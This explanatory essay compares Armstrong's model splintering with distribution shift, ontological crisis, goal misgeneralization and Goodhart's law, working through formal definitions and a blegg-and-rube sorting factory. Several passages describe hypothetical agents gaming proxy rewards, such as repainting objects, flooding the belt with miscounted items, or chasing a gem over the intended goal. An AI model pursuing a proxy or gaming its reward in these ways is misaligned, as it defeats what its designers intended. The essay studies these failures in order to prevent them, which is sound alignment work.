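# Model splintering compared with goal misgeneralization, distribution shift, ontological crisis and Goodhart's law

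## What the terms mean and what is in dispute

Model splintering is an AI safety term for what happens when the concepts used to state a goal break down because the agent pursuing it has adopted a new description of the world. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term in 2020 and often explains it with physics. In a September 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he pointed out that physicists had a concept of energy before relativity and now have a different one that plainly descends from it. Somebody had to extend the old concept to the new theory. A machine whose goal mentions "happiness" could adopt a new description of people before anyone has extended the concept of happiness to it.

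Researchers have four other names for similar problems: distribution shift (new data unlike the training data), ontological crisis (a goal that refers to things missing from the agent's new description of the world), goal misgeneralization (skills that carry over to a new setting while the goal does not), and Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes unreliable once someone optimizes it). Armstrong has suggested that most problems in AI safety are variants of splintering. If he is right, these four may be cases of one problem, and solving it would help with all of them. Otherwise, splintering may just be a new name for problems already covered by the other terms.

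### The basic vocabulary

A *feature* is a property used to describe the world, such as colour, pressure or "has touched the coin". A *world-model* is a description built out of features. It covers certain situations and makes predictions about them, for instance that red things in a particular factory are smooth. Both people and machines have world-models. The "model" in "model splintering" is a world-model, not a trained AI system.

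A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives these numbers and adjusts itself to get more of them. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that takes in what the agent observes and returns an action. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training a system on an objective does not ensure that it will pursue that objective rather than a proxy. A *proxy goal* here is a goal that matched the intended one throughout training.

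The *training distribution* is the mix of situations that the system met in training, with their frequencies. Situations unlike those are *out-of-distribution*.

### Bleggs and rubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, invented a pair of toy objects in the essay *Disguised Queries* (2008), and Armstrong later borrowed them. A new worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" and one for red cubes called "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs also have fur, flex when pressed and almost always glow in the dark, while rubes are smooth and hard and almost never glow. Then a purple egg arrives that is furred and flexible. It does not meet the definition of a blegg because it is not blue, but the supervisor says without hesitation that it belongs in the blegg bin.

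The essay then adds that bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, both useful to industry, but that about 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium instead. Such an object should go in the rube bin, but anyone asked whether it glows in the dark should guess that it does, as bleggs do. Yudkowsky concludes that "is this a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions. As long as those questions all have the same answer, nobody has to say which one they mean.

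A simpler version of the factory is enough to distinguish the five ideas. On the training belt, every blegg is blue, furred, egg-shaped and glowing, and every rube is red, smooth, cubic and dark. Engineers train a machine to sort them, giving it a reward of 1 for an object in the right bin and 0 for an object in the wrong one. The machine could get a perfect score by sorting on colour, texture, shape or glow alone, or on many combinations of these. All these rules fit the training data equally well, a condition known as *underspecification*.

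Now a red, furred cube comes down the belt. Its colour, shape and lack of glow point to the rube bin, but its fur points to the blegg bin. Most people would probably go with the majority of features, and Yudkowsky's worker could call the supervisor over. The machine applies whatever rule it happened to learn in training, and it has no supervisor to call unless the engineers provided one.

### Five descriptions of one red furred cube

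*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of data a system is trained on and the mix it receives later. The training belt carried no red furred cubes and the new belt carries one, so the term applies however the machine handles that cube. The phrase is widely used in machine learning and has no single inventor.

*Model splintering* occurs when features or concepts from one world-model break down in the move to another. For example, "rube" has one meaning while everything red is also smooth and cubic, but it could mean several things once the world-model allows red furred cubes. If a machine's reward depends on the number of rubes, counting red objects and counting smooth objects now give different totals. Armstrong calls this *reward splintering*. He published the general idea in 2020, and he and his co-author Rebecca Gorman later distinguished the two terms.

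An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent replaces its basic description of the world and its goal refers to things the new description lacks. The red furred cube causes no crisis while the machine still describes objects by colour, texture and shape. If the machine switches to a description in terms of quantum fields, "red cube" refers to nothing until someone translates it. De Blanc (2011) named the problem and made a first attempt at solving it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

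*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Suppose the engineers wanted the machine to sort by colour and rewarded it correctly every time, but it learned to sort by fur. It would pick up a red furred cube without fumbling, then put it in the blegg bin. The name comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022). Langosco and colleagues had used "objective robustness failure" for the same thing in an earlier version of their paper, then switched to the new name.

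*Goodhart's law* is the observation that optimizing a measure weakens or breaks its link with the thing it was meant to measure. Suppose the factory estimates its palladium by counting red objects and rewards the machine for a high count. If the machine can also influence what arrives on the belt, it may fill the belt with red furred cubes that contain no palladium. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. AI safety researchers use it more broadly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for example, applies it to any gap between a developer's intent and the objective a system has learned, and argues that the gap becomes dangerous when nothing limits the optimization.

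The five ideas overlap, but using one cube to illustrate them all does not make them the same idea. The story around the cube had to change each time. Distribution shift required only a new belt, while the ontological crisis required a complete change of description. Goal misgeneralization required engineers with an intention and a machine with skills. Goodhart's law required a machine that could act on what was being counted, and model splintering required a world-model in which "rube" had once been unambiguous.

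### Armstrong's claim, and his own doubt about it

In 2020 Armstrong wrote that "most problems in AI safety seem to be variants of model splintering", and that he had been able to connect almost every recent post he had read in the field to the idea. He cautioned that this was not necessarily a good sign, because "cure-alls cure nothing". His claim was, if anything, stronger two years later. When AXRP asked him how extending concepts across such breaks relates to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), he said that in a sense he saw it as the very centre.

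Armstrong expects such breadth because of how he thinks words work. His post *Reward splintering for AI design* argues that most descriptive labels, including "happiness" and "human being", stand for bundles of correlated features rather than anything fundamental. Happy people today smile, say that they are happy, remember yesterday and have bodies. These features could stop occurring together in many ways. A person with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a two-line program can print "I am happy". If nearly all labels are bundles, nearly every goal a person could write down is exposed to splintering, and we should expect the problem to appear throughout AI safety.

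The post also gives a case closer to an actual product. An AI system talks to people and is rewarded according to whether they then click "happy" or "disappointed". Suppose the system also starts tracking smiles and finds that they correlate almost perfectly with "happy" clicks. The reward could now be defined by either feature, which is harmless because pursuing one brings about the other. The reward splinters only when the system meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random. A second candidate for the meaning of a reward therefore causes harm only if the two candidates disagree in situations the system will actually face.

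AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Armstrong whether model splintering covered only discoveries about how the world works or also a visit to a slightly unfamiliar place. Armstrong replied that these were all on one continuum. At one end an agent's whole ontology changes, and at the other someone asks whether a car painted a new colour is still a car. The question about the car has one obvious answer, but some old concepts have two possible successors. For example, "it feels hot today" led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the neuroscience of feeling hot, and a goal about "temperature" could follow either.

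This breadth is attractive, but it is also a reason for doubt, because an idea that covers both repainted cars and quantum physics excludes very little. Armstrong told AXRP that his own formal version of splintering might be too general, that "universality properties in maths are cheap and easy", and that it is about as easy to construct toy examples in which concepts extend well as ones in which they do not. He thought the difficulty of extending human values was more a matter for experiment than for theory.

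Splintering is one of several candidates for a general theory. Langosco and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a failure to generalize out-of-distribution, which would make distribution shift the broader category. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats errors in learning a goal and errors in specifying it as two sources of the same Goodhart failure. If each of these concepts can cover related ones, splintering's ability to do so is weak evidence that it is the fundamental concept.

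### Three tests

What would distinguish a unifying idea from a new label? Three questions do most of the work.

One question is whether each rival idea can be translated into the language of splintering without loss. The translation has to cover the same examples as the original and exclude the same ones. Shah and colleagues insist that goal misgeneralization is a strict subset of generalization failures. A machine that jams on the red furred cube has failed, but it has not misgeneralized a goal, because it no longer shows any competence. If "splintering" applies equally to that machine and to one that places the cube neatly in the wrong bin, the translation loses the distinction that "goal misgeneralization" was coined to make. Translating in the other direction could also lose something, because splintering might pick out a feature that "distribution shift" does not capture, such as the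 moment at which a world-model changes.

One test of the translation is whether it predicts anything that the rival idea did not. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues closely resembles the red furred cube example. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so that it could follow either shape or colour. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which the way to the gem led through the red line. This is easy to describe as splintering, because "yellow" and "line" had always gone together and now did not. But that description would have fitted just as well if the agent had gone for the red line. Langosco and colleagues expect that a learned proxy will tend to be easier to learn than the intended goal, but this does not predict that colour would beat shape. To pass the test, splintering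 should yield a forecast of its own, perhaps about which feature wins or about when an agent can detect that its goal has become ambiguous.

One test of the translation is whether it suggests a remedy that the rival idea did not. Both of the 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization found that more varied training helped, but an engineer could think of that without a theory of splintering. Armstrong's proposals are more distinctive. He wants the agent to detect when several reward functions fit its training data but disagree elsewhere, and then either act cautiously with respect to all of them or ask people the question that best separates them. In the factory, the machine would have a supervisor and a rule for when to call her. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an attempt to build something like this, called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), and tests it in a video game. However, Armstrong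 acknowledged in 2020 that his cautious agent closely resembled inverse reward design, an existing method that treats the training reward as only evidence about the true one. Because others reached a similar remedy without the term "splintering", it is weaker evidence of the translation's value than a remedy that depended on the idea.

These tests apply to the formal definitions, the experiments with game-playing agents and the observations of language models, and an idea could pass one test and fail another. For example, a definition can settle whether a translation loses anything but leave open whether the translation is useful.

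## The formal definition of model splintering

Armstrong published his formal definition in 2020, in a long post with a shorter technical companion. He wanted to compare one imperfect world-model with the next, because nobody has a perfect description of reality. The definition therefore starts with what a world-model is and when one improves on another, then covers what happens to a reward function when moving between them.

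### World-models and refinements

A world-model M = {F, E, Q} has three parts. F is the set of features. E is the set of situations (Armstrong calls them "environments") in which the world-model works, where each situation is a combination of feature values. Q is a probability distribution used to make predictions. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that a situation belongs to the group E₁, given that it belongs to the group E₂. In Newtonian mechanics, F includes mass, velocity and time, and E excludes the extreme speeds and energies at which the theory fails. Working out the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume also counts as a prediction, even though it doesn't concern the future.

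Each feature is a label together with a set of possible values. The label doesn't affect the mathematics. "Temperature" and "frequency of light" both take positive numbers as values, so without their labels they would look identical. Most of a feature's meaning comes from Q. If Q contains the ideal gas laws, one feature is related to pressure, volume and amount of gas as temperature is, whatever its label. A feature that gets its meaning from its links to other features can lose it when those links change.

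A second world-model, M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, is a *refinement* of M if it covers every situation M covered and is better by some chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong defines "covers" precisely with a map q, which sends each situation in E∗₀, a subset of E∗, to its counterpart in E. Every old situation must have at least one new counterpart and may have many. Situations in E∗ outside E∗₀ have no counterpart in the old world-model.

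The two sets of predictions use different features, so someone has to translate before comparing them. The translated predictions are

Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new situations that q sends into E₁. M∗ refines M if Q∗₀ is at least as good as Q.

Armstrong's main illustration is the step from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and is the same for all gases. The van der Waals equation accounts for the space the molecules take up, among other things, so its predictions differ from gas to gas. F∗ therefore has the four old features plus the volume occupied by one mole of the molecules. A single situation in the old model, such as a litre of gas at a certain temperature and pressure, becomes many situations in the new one, one for each molecular volume. The map q merges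 them back into one by dropping the new feature. If we average the van der Waals predictions over the gases actually present, we get predictions in terms of the old features that are at least as accurate as those of the ideal gas law.

Armstrong's slides, *"Generalised" models*, continue the series with models of bouncing atoms and then quantum models. He told AXRP that the ideal gas laws reappear as statistics of the bouncing atoms if there is only one type of atom, but may not match if there are several. He thinks most real changes of theory are mixed in this way, with people refining their understanding and also discovering that part of it was wrong.

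A refinement need not add features. Replacing an angle with its sine in a law of refraction improves the predictions without changing the features or situations. Extending Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the solar system keeps the features and adds situations, as does moving an AI system from its training environment to a larger test environment. *Generalised models as a category* restates the scheme in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. Armstrong was "not fully sold" on category theory but thought the exercise had made him more careful. He went on to imperfect morphisms, which are maps between world-models whose predictions match only roughly, in *Generalised models*, the sequence that collects these posts.

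### Carrying a reward into the new world-model

Suppose R is a reward function defined on the features of M. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R∗ on the features of M∗ such that

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀.

The equation gives a new situation the same reward as its old counterpart. It does not determine the reward for situations that have no counterpart.

In the blegg factory, let M contain only colour and texture. Its situations contain only ordinary bleggs and rubes, and Q predicts that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. The reward R counts red objects. Let M∗ add shape and glow. "Count red objects", "count smooth objects", "count cubes" and "count dark objects" are all refactorings of R, since each gives every old object the same score as R. Any weighted sum of the four is also a refactoring, provided the weights add up to 1.

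The weights may even be negative. One of Armstrong's examples is

cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red,

where each word is worth 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not. An ordinary rube gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, and an ordinary blegg gets 0. This formula penalizes redness, which is the one feature the engineers had in mind, and yet it makes no mistakes in training.

| Reward | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Red, furred, dark cube | Blue, smooth, dark cube |
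| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Count smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red, smooth, cube and dark, weighted 0.25 each | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Training on ordinary objects could never distinguish these four rewards, but each assigns a different value to the red furred cube. The blue cube is more worrying because the last formula assigns it twice the value of a genuine rube, so a machine pursuing that reward could increase it by painting its rubes blue.

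Armstrong points out that the odd formula is harmless as long as the old correlations hold. Suppose the machine can see only that an object is red. Its formula wrongly counts red against the object. But according to Q, red things are smooth, dark and cubic, so the machine can infer those features and still arrive at a score of 1.

### When a reward splinters

Under Armstrong's definition, a reward splinters only if its refactorings differ on something that could happen in the new world-model, so having more than one feature to define it by is not enough. Adding shape and glow makes it possible to describe a blue cube, but if Q∗ gives blue cubes a probability of zero, the refactorings still agree on everything that could happen. Armstrong also considers a finer colour scale, in which some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs are bluish-purple. The old world-model classed the reddish-purple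 rubes as red, so a refactoring has to count them with the red ones. That count still matches the counts of smooth objects, cubes and dark objects, so the reward has not splintered.

Suppose a world of a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs also contains one red furred cube. "Count red" and "count smooth" differ by 1 in any situation that contains the cube. If any disagreement between refactorings were enough for splintering, this one object would splinter the reward.

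That simple definition has a worse problem. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube, red, smooth, cubic and dark, with palladium inside, and consider the reward "count red objects, except for that one". The object did not exist in the old world-model, so the exception makes no difference to any old situation, and the contrived reward is a valid refactoring. But it disagrees with "count red" about the new object. By the simple definition, any new object would therefore splinter every reward, even if it were an exact copy of a familiar one, and so would running the factory for a few seconds longer. Armstrong compares this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which can mean green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

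To exclude such cases, Armstrong restricts the definition to *natural* refactorings, which approximately match the old reward and are simple to state. The refinement from M to M∗ splinters R if R has no unique natural refactoring on M∗. Usually this means that several exist and disagree by more than we are willing to tolerate, although the technical companion's definition also covers a reward with no natural refactoring at all. The restriction excludes "count red except for that one" as contrived, but keeps both "count red" and "count smooth". We could treat these two as equal if there were one furred cube among a billion rubes, since it would hardly change either total, but not if half the red objects on the belt had fur.

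The same definition extends to features and whole world-models. A refinement splinters a feature if it splinters a reward that is 1 when the feature takes a certain value and 0 when it does not. It splinters a world-model if it splinters at least one of its features. Armstrong's example is the feature "total rest mass" in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a box of gas is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, the motion of the molecules adds to the mass of the box, so someone who wants to keep the old term has to choose between the sum over the parts and the mass of the whole.

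Since one broken feature is enough, almost any serious scientific advance splinters a world-model in this sense. Model splintering alone is therefore a poor warning sign. A machine that sorts cubes, for example, can still do its job after its world-model is updated to include relativity. The safety concern is whether a refinement splinters the reward that a particular agent is pursuing.

### Why the route matters

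A refactoring of a refactoring of R is also a refactoring of R. The same is not always true of natural refactorings, as Armstrong shows with an example that has practical consequences.

In training, all red objects are cubes and all blue objects are eggs, but in the wider world colour and shape vary independently. The engineers describe the training objects by colour alone and reward the machine for counting red ones.

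Suppose the machine first applies this colour-only description to the wider world. "Count red" is then the only natural refactoring, because colour is the only feature available. Next, the machine adds shape. Every object in the wider world already has a counterpart in the colour-only description, and a blue cube's counterpart is a blue object with a score of 0. "Count cubes" would give the cube 1, which breaks the equation, so "count red" is again the natural refactoring.

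If the machine moves directly from the training description to the wider world with both features, only red cubes and blue eggs have counterparts in the training description, so nothing determines the score of a blue cube. "Count red" and "count cubes" are equally natural ways to extend the reward, and the reward splinters.

Both routes end in the same world-model, but in the stepwise version the machine chose colour before it could describe shape, then treated that choice as part of the evidence. Armstrong concludes that an AI system should compare each new world-model directly with a model of its training environment. Comparing it only with the previous one could hide an ambiguity that the training data never resolved.

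The example also shows that splintering depends on E∗₀, the set of new situations that have old counterparts. Exact refactorings can disagree only outside E∗₀, because the equation fixes their values within it. Anyone who applies the definition must decide whether a blue cube corresponds to "a blue object", which gives the reward a clear meaning, or to nothing the engineers had in mind, which gives a splintered reward.

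### How much rests on "simple"

Armstrong acknowledged the "caveats and weaselly terms" in his own definition, which uses "simply" twice and relies on an unspecified idea of approximate equality. He suggested measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering instead of treating each as a yes-or-no question.

His later post *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes such a measure. Each candidate reward r gets a weight

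f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d(r, R) is its distance from the given reward on the labelled training data and c(r) is its complexity. A simple candidate that fits the data well therefore gets a large weight. Let m(r) be the highest value of r that the agent could expect if it pursued r and nothing else. The amount of splintering is then

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term adds up what the agent could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately. The second is the best it could do with a single plan for the weighted mixture. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when one plan is best for every candidate.

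Suppose our sorting machine can order one crate of ten objects, and "count red" and "count smooth" each have a weight of 0.5. If ordinary rubes are for sale, a crate of them scores 10 on each count and on their mixture, so the measure is 10 − 10 = 0. If the supplier has only red furred cubes and blue smooth ones, the machine could score 10 on either count alone, but no crate scores more than 5 on the mixture, so the measure is 10 − 5 = 5.

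In the first case it would make no difference if red furred cubes were also for sale, because ordinary rubes would still satisfy both candidates. The measure therefore detects an unavoidable conflict between goals, which is not quite the same as a disagreement between two definitions. This seems like an improvement for an agent deciding what to do. But someone still has to specify the complexity function, which replaces the vague word "simple", and the threshold at which the machine should react.

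More fundamentally, "simple" is hard to define because simplicity depends on the features. In Armstrong's example, a world-model gains a new feature, which is either temperature or its divergence from the standard value. If the factory was at standard temperature throughout training, the divergence was always 0, so a reward that includes it with any weight matches the training data perfectly. To get the same effect with plain temperature, the formula would have to include the standard value. The two features carry the same information, but a strange refactoring looks simple only when the feature is divergence.

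Armstrong gave an example from image classification on AXRP. The training images show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could just as well use the upper left curve of one of the zeros, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong said that counting exactly two candidates was "a human judgment of what features are important". Which features are worth separating depends on the unlabelled images the program is given later. If many show a zero above a one, it is useful to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. If the images combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, other features are useful.

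People presumably have such judgments because they grew up needing them. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* gives a similar account, in which people develop mental tools for everyday life long before they learn about Bayesian reasoning. A machine with a different history might find different things simple. According to *Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability*, if an algorithm has to depart from a person's simple picture of what it should do, it should do so with as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible. This explains well, in human terms, what "natural" is for, but not how to compute it.

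Armstrong partly answers the worry about features. He imagines two agents that each track only two of the blegg features, with none in common. One might use colour and texture, and the other shape and glow. They agree on every object in training. When both move to a fuller world-model that contains all the features, they also agree on whether a natural refactoring exists. So agents can start with different features and still reach the same result, but only because they end up with the same fuller world-model, and the result depends on that model's features.

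A commenter on the 2020 post imagined that the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave them alone, so the right extension of its reward is "count the red objects, except for that one", which is the kind of rule that naturalness was meant to exclude. The commenter thought that deferring to people might solve this, but warned that a machine might track too few features to notice that it should defer.

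I think the display case shows that the definition's reliance on naturalness works only for a machine that already has the concepts that matter to the people around it. If "on display" is among the machine's features, "count red objects that are not on display" is a short and sensible rule. It fits the training data as well as "count red" does, so the reward splinters and the machine has a reason to ask. If "on display" is not among its features, the exception looks arbitrary, so the machine finds a single natural refactoring and empties the display case without any sign of ambiguity.

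### Shah's summary and the later definitions

Rohin Shah, first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, summarized the 2020 post for the Alignment Newsletter. He interpreted splintering as a coarse model breaking into a finer one, so that one situation in the coarse model corresponds to many in the finer one. For example, "one litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" splinters into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Likewise, "honour" has splintered into several more specific ideas, and it is unclear how a reward for honour should apply to them.

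This is easier to grasp than the formal version but not equivalent to it. The one-to-many mapping is the map q read backwards, and is a feature of refinement in general. Under an exact refactoring, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen both get the old reward for a litre of gas, so splitting gas into the two cannot cause a disagreement. The red furred cube does cause one, and it has no counterpart in the old world-model. Shah's honour example is still persuasive. Someone who learns that "honour" covered both integrity and vengeance may want to reward only one of them, even in situations that the old concept covered. Armstrong's equation allows this only to the extent that "approximately equal" is loose.

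In 2022, Armstrong and Gorman separated four terms that they had previously grouped together. They kept *model splintering* for the general breakdown of concepts between world-models, and used *value splintering*, or reward splintering, for when that breakdown invalidates a reward function, goal or preference. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a feature or concept from one world-model to another, and *value extrapolation* is the special case where the concept is a value, goal or something similar. The two kinds of extrapolation are meant to solve the two kinds of splintering.

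These definitions reverse the order of the 2020 mathematics, which began with rewards and used them to define splintering for features and world-models. They also omit simplicity, approximation and the map q. That makes them easier to apply outside the formalism, but they include no test for whether a concept has broken down.

One case in the 2022 post is attainable utility, a formal measure that researchers designed to limit an AI system's power and side effects. An agent that preserves attainable utility stays within such limits in typical situations but may not in more general ones. Armstrong and Gorman say that the concepts of power and side effect have splintered, but they add in a footnote that one could equally say the concepts are unchanged and a correlation between them has failed. They see little difference between the two descriptions because they regard most labels as names for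 bundles of correlated features.

A commenter on that post asked how splintering differs from underspecification and other established terms for cases where many predictors fit the same data. The formal definition partly answers this. Underspecification can arise within one fixed set of features, whereas splintering is defined by a move between two world-models and considers only the natural candidates. But a refinement may keep all its features and only add situations, in which case the main difference is the restriction to natural candidates.

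*Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines model splintering more plainly, as the environment changing so much that old definitions are no longer valid, whether because of new technology or for some other reason. For example, people used to define death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. A police AI trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the many "deaths" they cause. In the earlier definitions, splintering came from moving from one description of the world to another, but here the world itself has changed. The 2020 formalism allows both, since M∗ may differ from M in its features, its situations or both.

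## Theory: splintering compared with distribution shift

Distribution shift is the most established of the four ideas compared with splintering here. In 2020 Armstrong wrote that, in the language of traditional machine learning, all the issues in his post could be connected to out-of-distribution behaviour. Splintering adds little to the large literature on distribution shift unless the two ideas differ, in which case there should be examples of one without the other.

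### Three kinds of shift

A supervised learning problem has inputs X and labels Y. In the factory, let X be an object's appearance and Y the metal inside it. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination, and it factorizes in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, classifies shifts by which part of this equation changes. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. In *concept shift*, or concept drift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three categories for shifts that affect large pretrained models.

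Suppose the training belt carried 1,000 red cubes, all containing palladium, and 1,000 blue eggs, of which 980 contained vanadium and 20 palladium. Label shift occurs if the supply of vanadium objects then halves while the mix of shapes and colors among objects with each metal stays the same. The belt now carries 510 blue eggs, 20 of them with palladium, so the chance that a blue egg contains palladium has risen from 2% to almost 4%. A machine that learned the old figure is now wrong, although no new kind of object has appeared.

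We can express the three kinds in terms of F, E and Q by treating both appearance and metal as features in F. Q then gives all the probabilities.

| Kind of shift | What changes in Q | What stays the same in Q | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate | How often each appearance occurs | The metal to expect from each appearance | Twice as many red cubes arrive, with their usual contents |
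| Label | How often each metal occurs | The appearance to expect from each metal | Half as many vanadium objects arrive, looking as they always did |
| Concept | The metal to expect from each appearance | How often each appearance occurs | Half the red cubes now contain vanadium |

Actual shifts often mix different types. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate and label shift are popular assumptions partly because they are easy to compute with, but critics have found them insufficient for common tasks. It studies a broader kind of shift that includes both. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind for any learner, because no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs.

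F is the same in every row of the table. E also stays the same if the shift only changes how often familiar situations occur, but it grows if the shift introduces new ones, such as red cubes containing vanadium. If F and E are both unchanged, every situation is its own counterpart, so Armstrong's refactoring equation determines the reward everywhere. A change in frequencies alone therefore cannot splinter a reward under the exact version of his definition.

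The approximate version allows small differences between the totals. "Count red objects" and "count palladium objects" gave totals of 1,000 and 1,020 on the training belt, which we might accept as a match. If the supplier then sends 2,000 blue eggs with palladium instead of 20, the totals become 1,000 and 3,000, and the reward has splintered because the exceptions are no longer rare.

Whether concept shift causes splintering depends on what the label is. If the label is the metal, filling half the red cubes with vanadium leaves the count of red objects at 1,000 but cuts the count of palladium objects to 520, so the reward splinters. If the label is the correct bin, and the manager decides that ordinary rubes now belong with the bleggs, P(Y | X) changes but nothing splinters. This is because a refactoring has to give old objects their old reward, and the manager has adopted a new goal that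 changes it.

### Holtman's cats and dogs

Koen Holtman, who had written a paper on how an agent's symbols can lose their connection to the world, commented on the 2020 post that the link between splintering and out-of-distribution behaviour was weak. He imagined a classifier that is trained on correctly labelled pictures of black cats and white dogs and learns to tell them apart by colour. When its engineers then show it white cats and black dogs, it mislabels them.

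In this example F contains a symbol for every possible picture, plus "cat" and "dog". The classifier uses the same F and Q throughout, so the errors were not caused by a refinement of its world-model. Holtman concluded that moving out-of-distribution happens to a system, whereas splintering is something a machine-learning system does to itself. He also offered a second reading, in which splintering can occur either because the system lands out-of-distribution or because it updates its own model. He thought some of Armstrong's measures would detect both causes and others would detect only the updates.

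Holtman added that F never changes in most machine-learning systems, including most deep neural networks, because learning changes only the parameters that represent Q. Networks that can add nodes, or systems that build causal graphs as they go, would be more natural examples of a changing F. But he acknowledged that a modeller can describe any system as having a fixed F by putting all its changes into Q. This weakens his distinction, because whether a system's features have changed then depends partly on how the modeller describes it.

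Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, given that insights about one situation might apply to the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. Engineers can guard against a shift by improving the agent's surroundings or making the agent detect that it has left the training distribution. They can guard against harmful updates by changing the learning system so that dangerous kinds of splintering become less likely. He agreed that once something has gone wrong, the options are much the same, such as switching the agent off.

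Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself when it suspects it is out of distribution. Holtman pointed out that researchers already had many ways to measure uncertainty and respond to it, such as asking a supervisor, slowing down or avoiding the uncertain region. He thought these methods suppress all kinds of failures but couldn't be expected to catch every bad situation. Armstrong answered that detection would be a matter of degree, and only one part of automating how an agent handles such situations.

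The role of E in the cat example settles much of the disagreement, but neither of them discussed it. If E contains only pictures like those in training, white cats are outside it. Extending E to include them is a refinement in Armstrong's sense, even though F is unchanged. "Cat" could now mean either a dark animal or a cat-shaped one, so a reward for finding cats splinters. But if E contains every possible picture, the reward already has a value for white cats, so nothing splinters and the classifier is just wrong about them.

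The choice of E depends on whose world-model we are describing. The engineers always knew that white cats exist, so for them "cat" never became ambiguous. The only cats in the classifier's training data were dark. We can say from outside that its training reward has splintered, but the classifier can't detect this because it doesn't build a second world-model and compare it with the first. This supports Holtman's point about prevention, because engineers would have to add the comparison that Armstrong wants an agent to make.

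Holtman also proposed a way to prevent splintering caused by updates to the world-model. The designers would define the reward using only sensor readings and motor commands that every later refinement keeps. The reward would then stay well defined however much the rest of the world-model changed. But this would not help with the red furred cube, because the machine can't work out from the camera's "red" reading, however clear, whether the engineers want that cube in the rube bin.

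In the 2020 formalism, splintering and distribution shift can each occur without the other, but Armstrong and his co-authors later described the relation differently. *CoinRun* states that model splintering between training and test environments results in a distribution shift. Like *Concept Extrapolation*, it treats splintering as a change in the world, so on that definition some shift must accompany it. But the causal order seems backwards, because the arrival of a red furred cube changes the data, and that change causes the trouble with the word "rube".

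### Either one without the other

Two cases show this. Both follow from the definitions, and neither comes from an experiment.

A distribution can shift without the model splintering. Suppose the supplier sends rubes twice the usual size. The machine has never received rubes this large, so the distribution has shifted. But they are still red, smooth, cubic and dark, so every natural refactoring of "count rubes" gives each of them a 1. The repainted car that Armstrong discussed on AXRP is another example.

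The machine may still fail, for example if the large rubes are too big for its gripper or fill the camera's view with a red blur. Distribution shift covers any failure on unfamiliar data, from a jammed gripper to goal misgeneralization, whereas reward splintering concerns only whether the goal is still clear. Translating "distribution shift" as "splintering" would leave out many ordinary failures of perception and skill.

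Splintering can happen without a distribution shift. Suppose the belt carries the same mix of ordinary bleggs and rubes as in training, but the machine discovers that their colour is only paint and that a spray gun is within reach. It adds "repainted" to its features, and its new world-model gives some probability to blue smooth cubes, which have no counterpart in the old one. "Count red" and "count smooth" give different results for these cubes, so the reward splinters.

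The data would shift only if the machine used the spray gun. An agent that checked for splintering could ask the engineers what they wanted before it painted anything, but a detector that monitored the belt would find nothing unusual until afterwards. This is an advantage of examining the world-model as well as the data. It is limited to agents whose world-model can represent their possible actions, which excludes Holtman's classifier.

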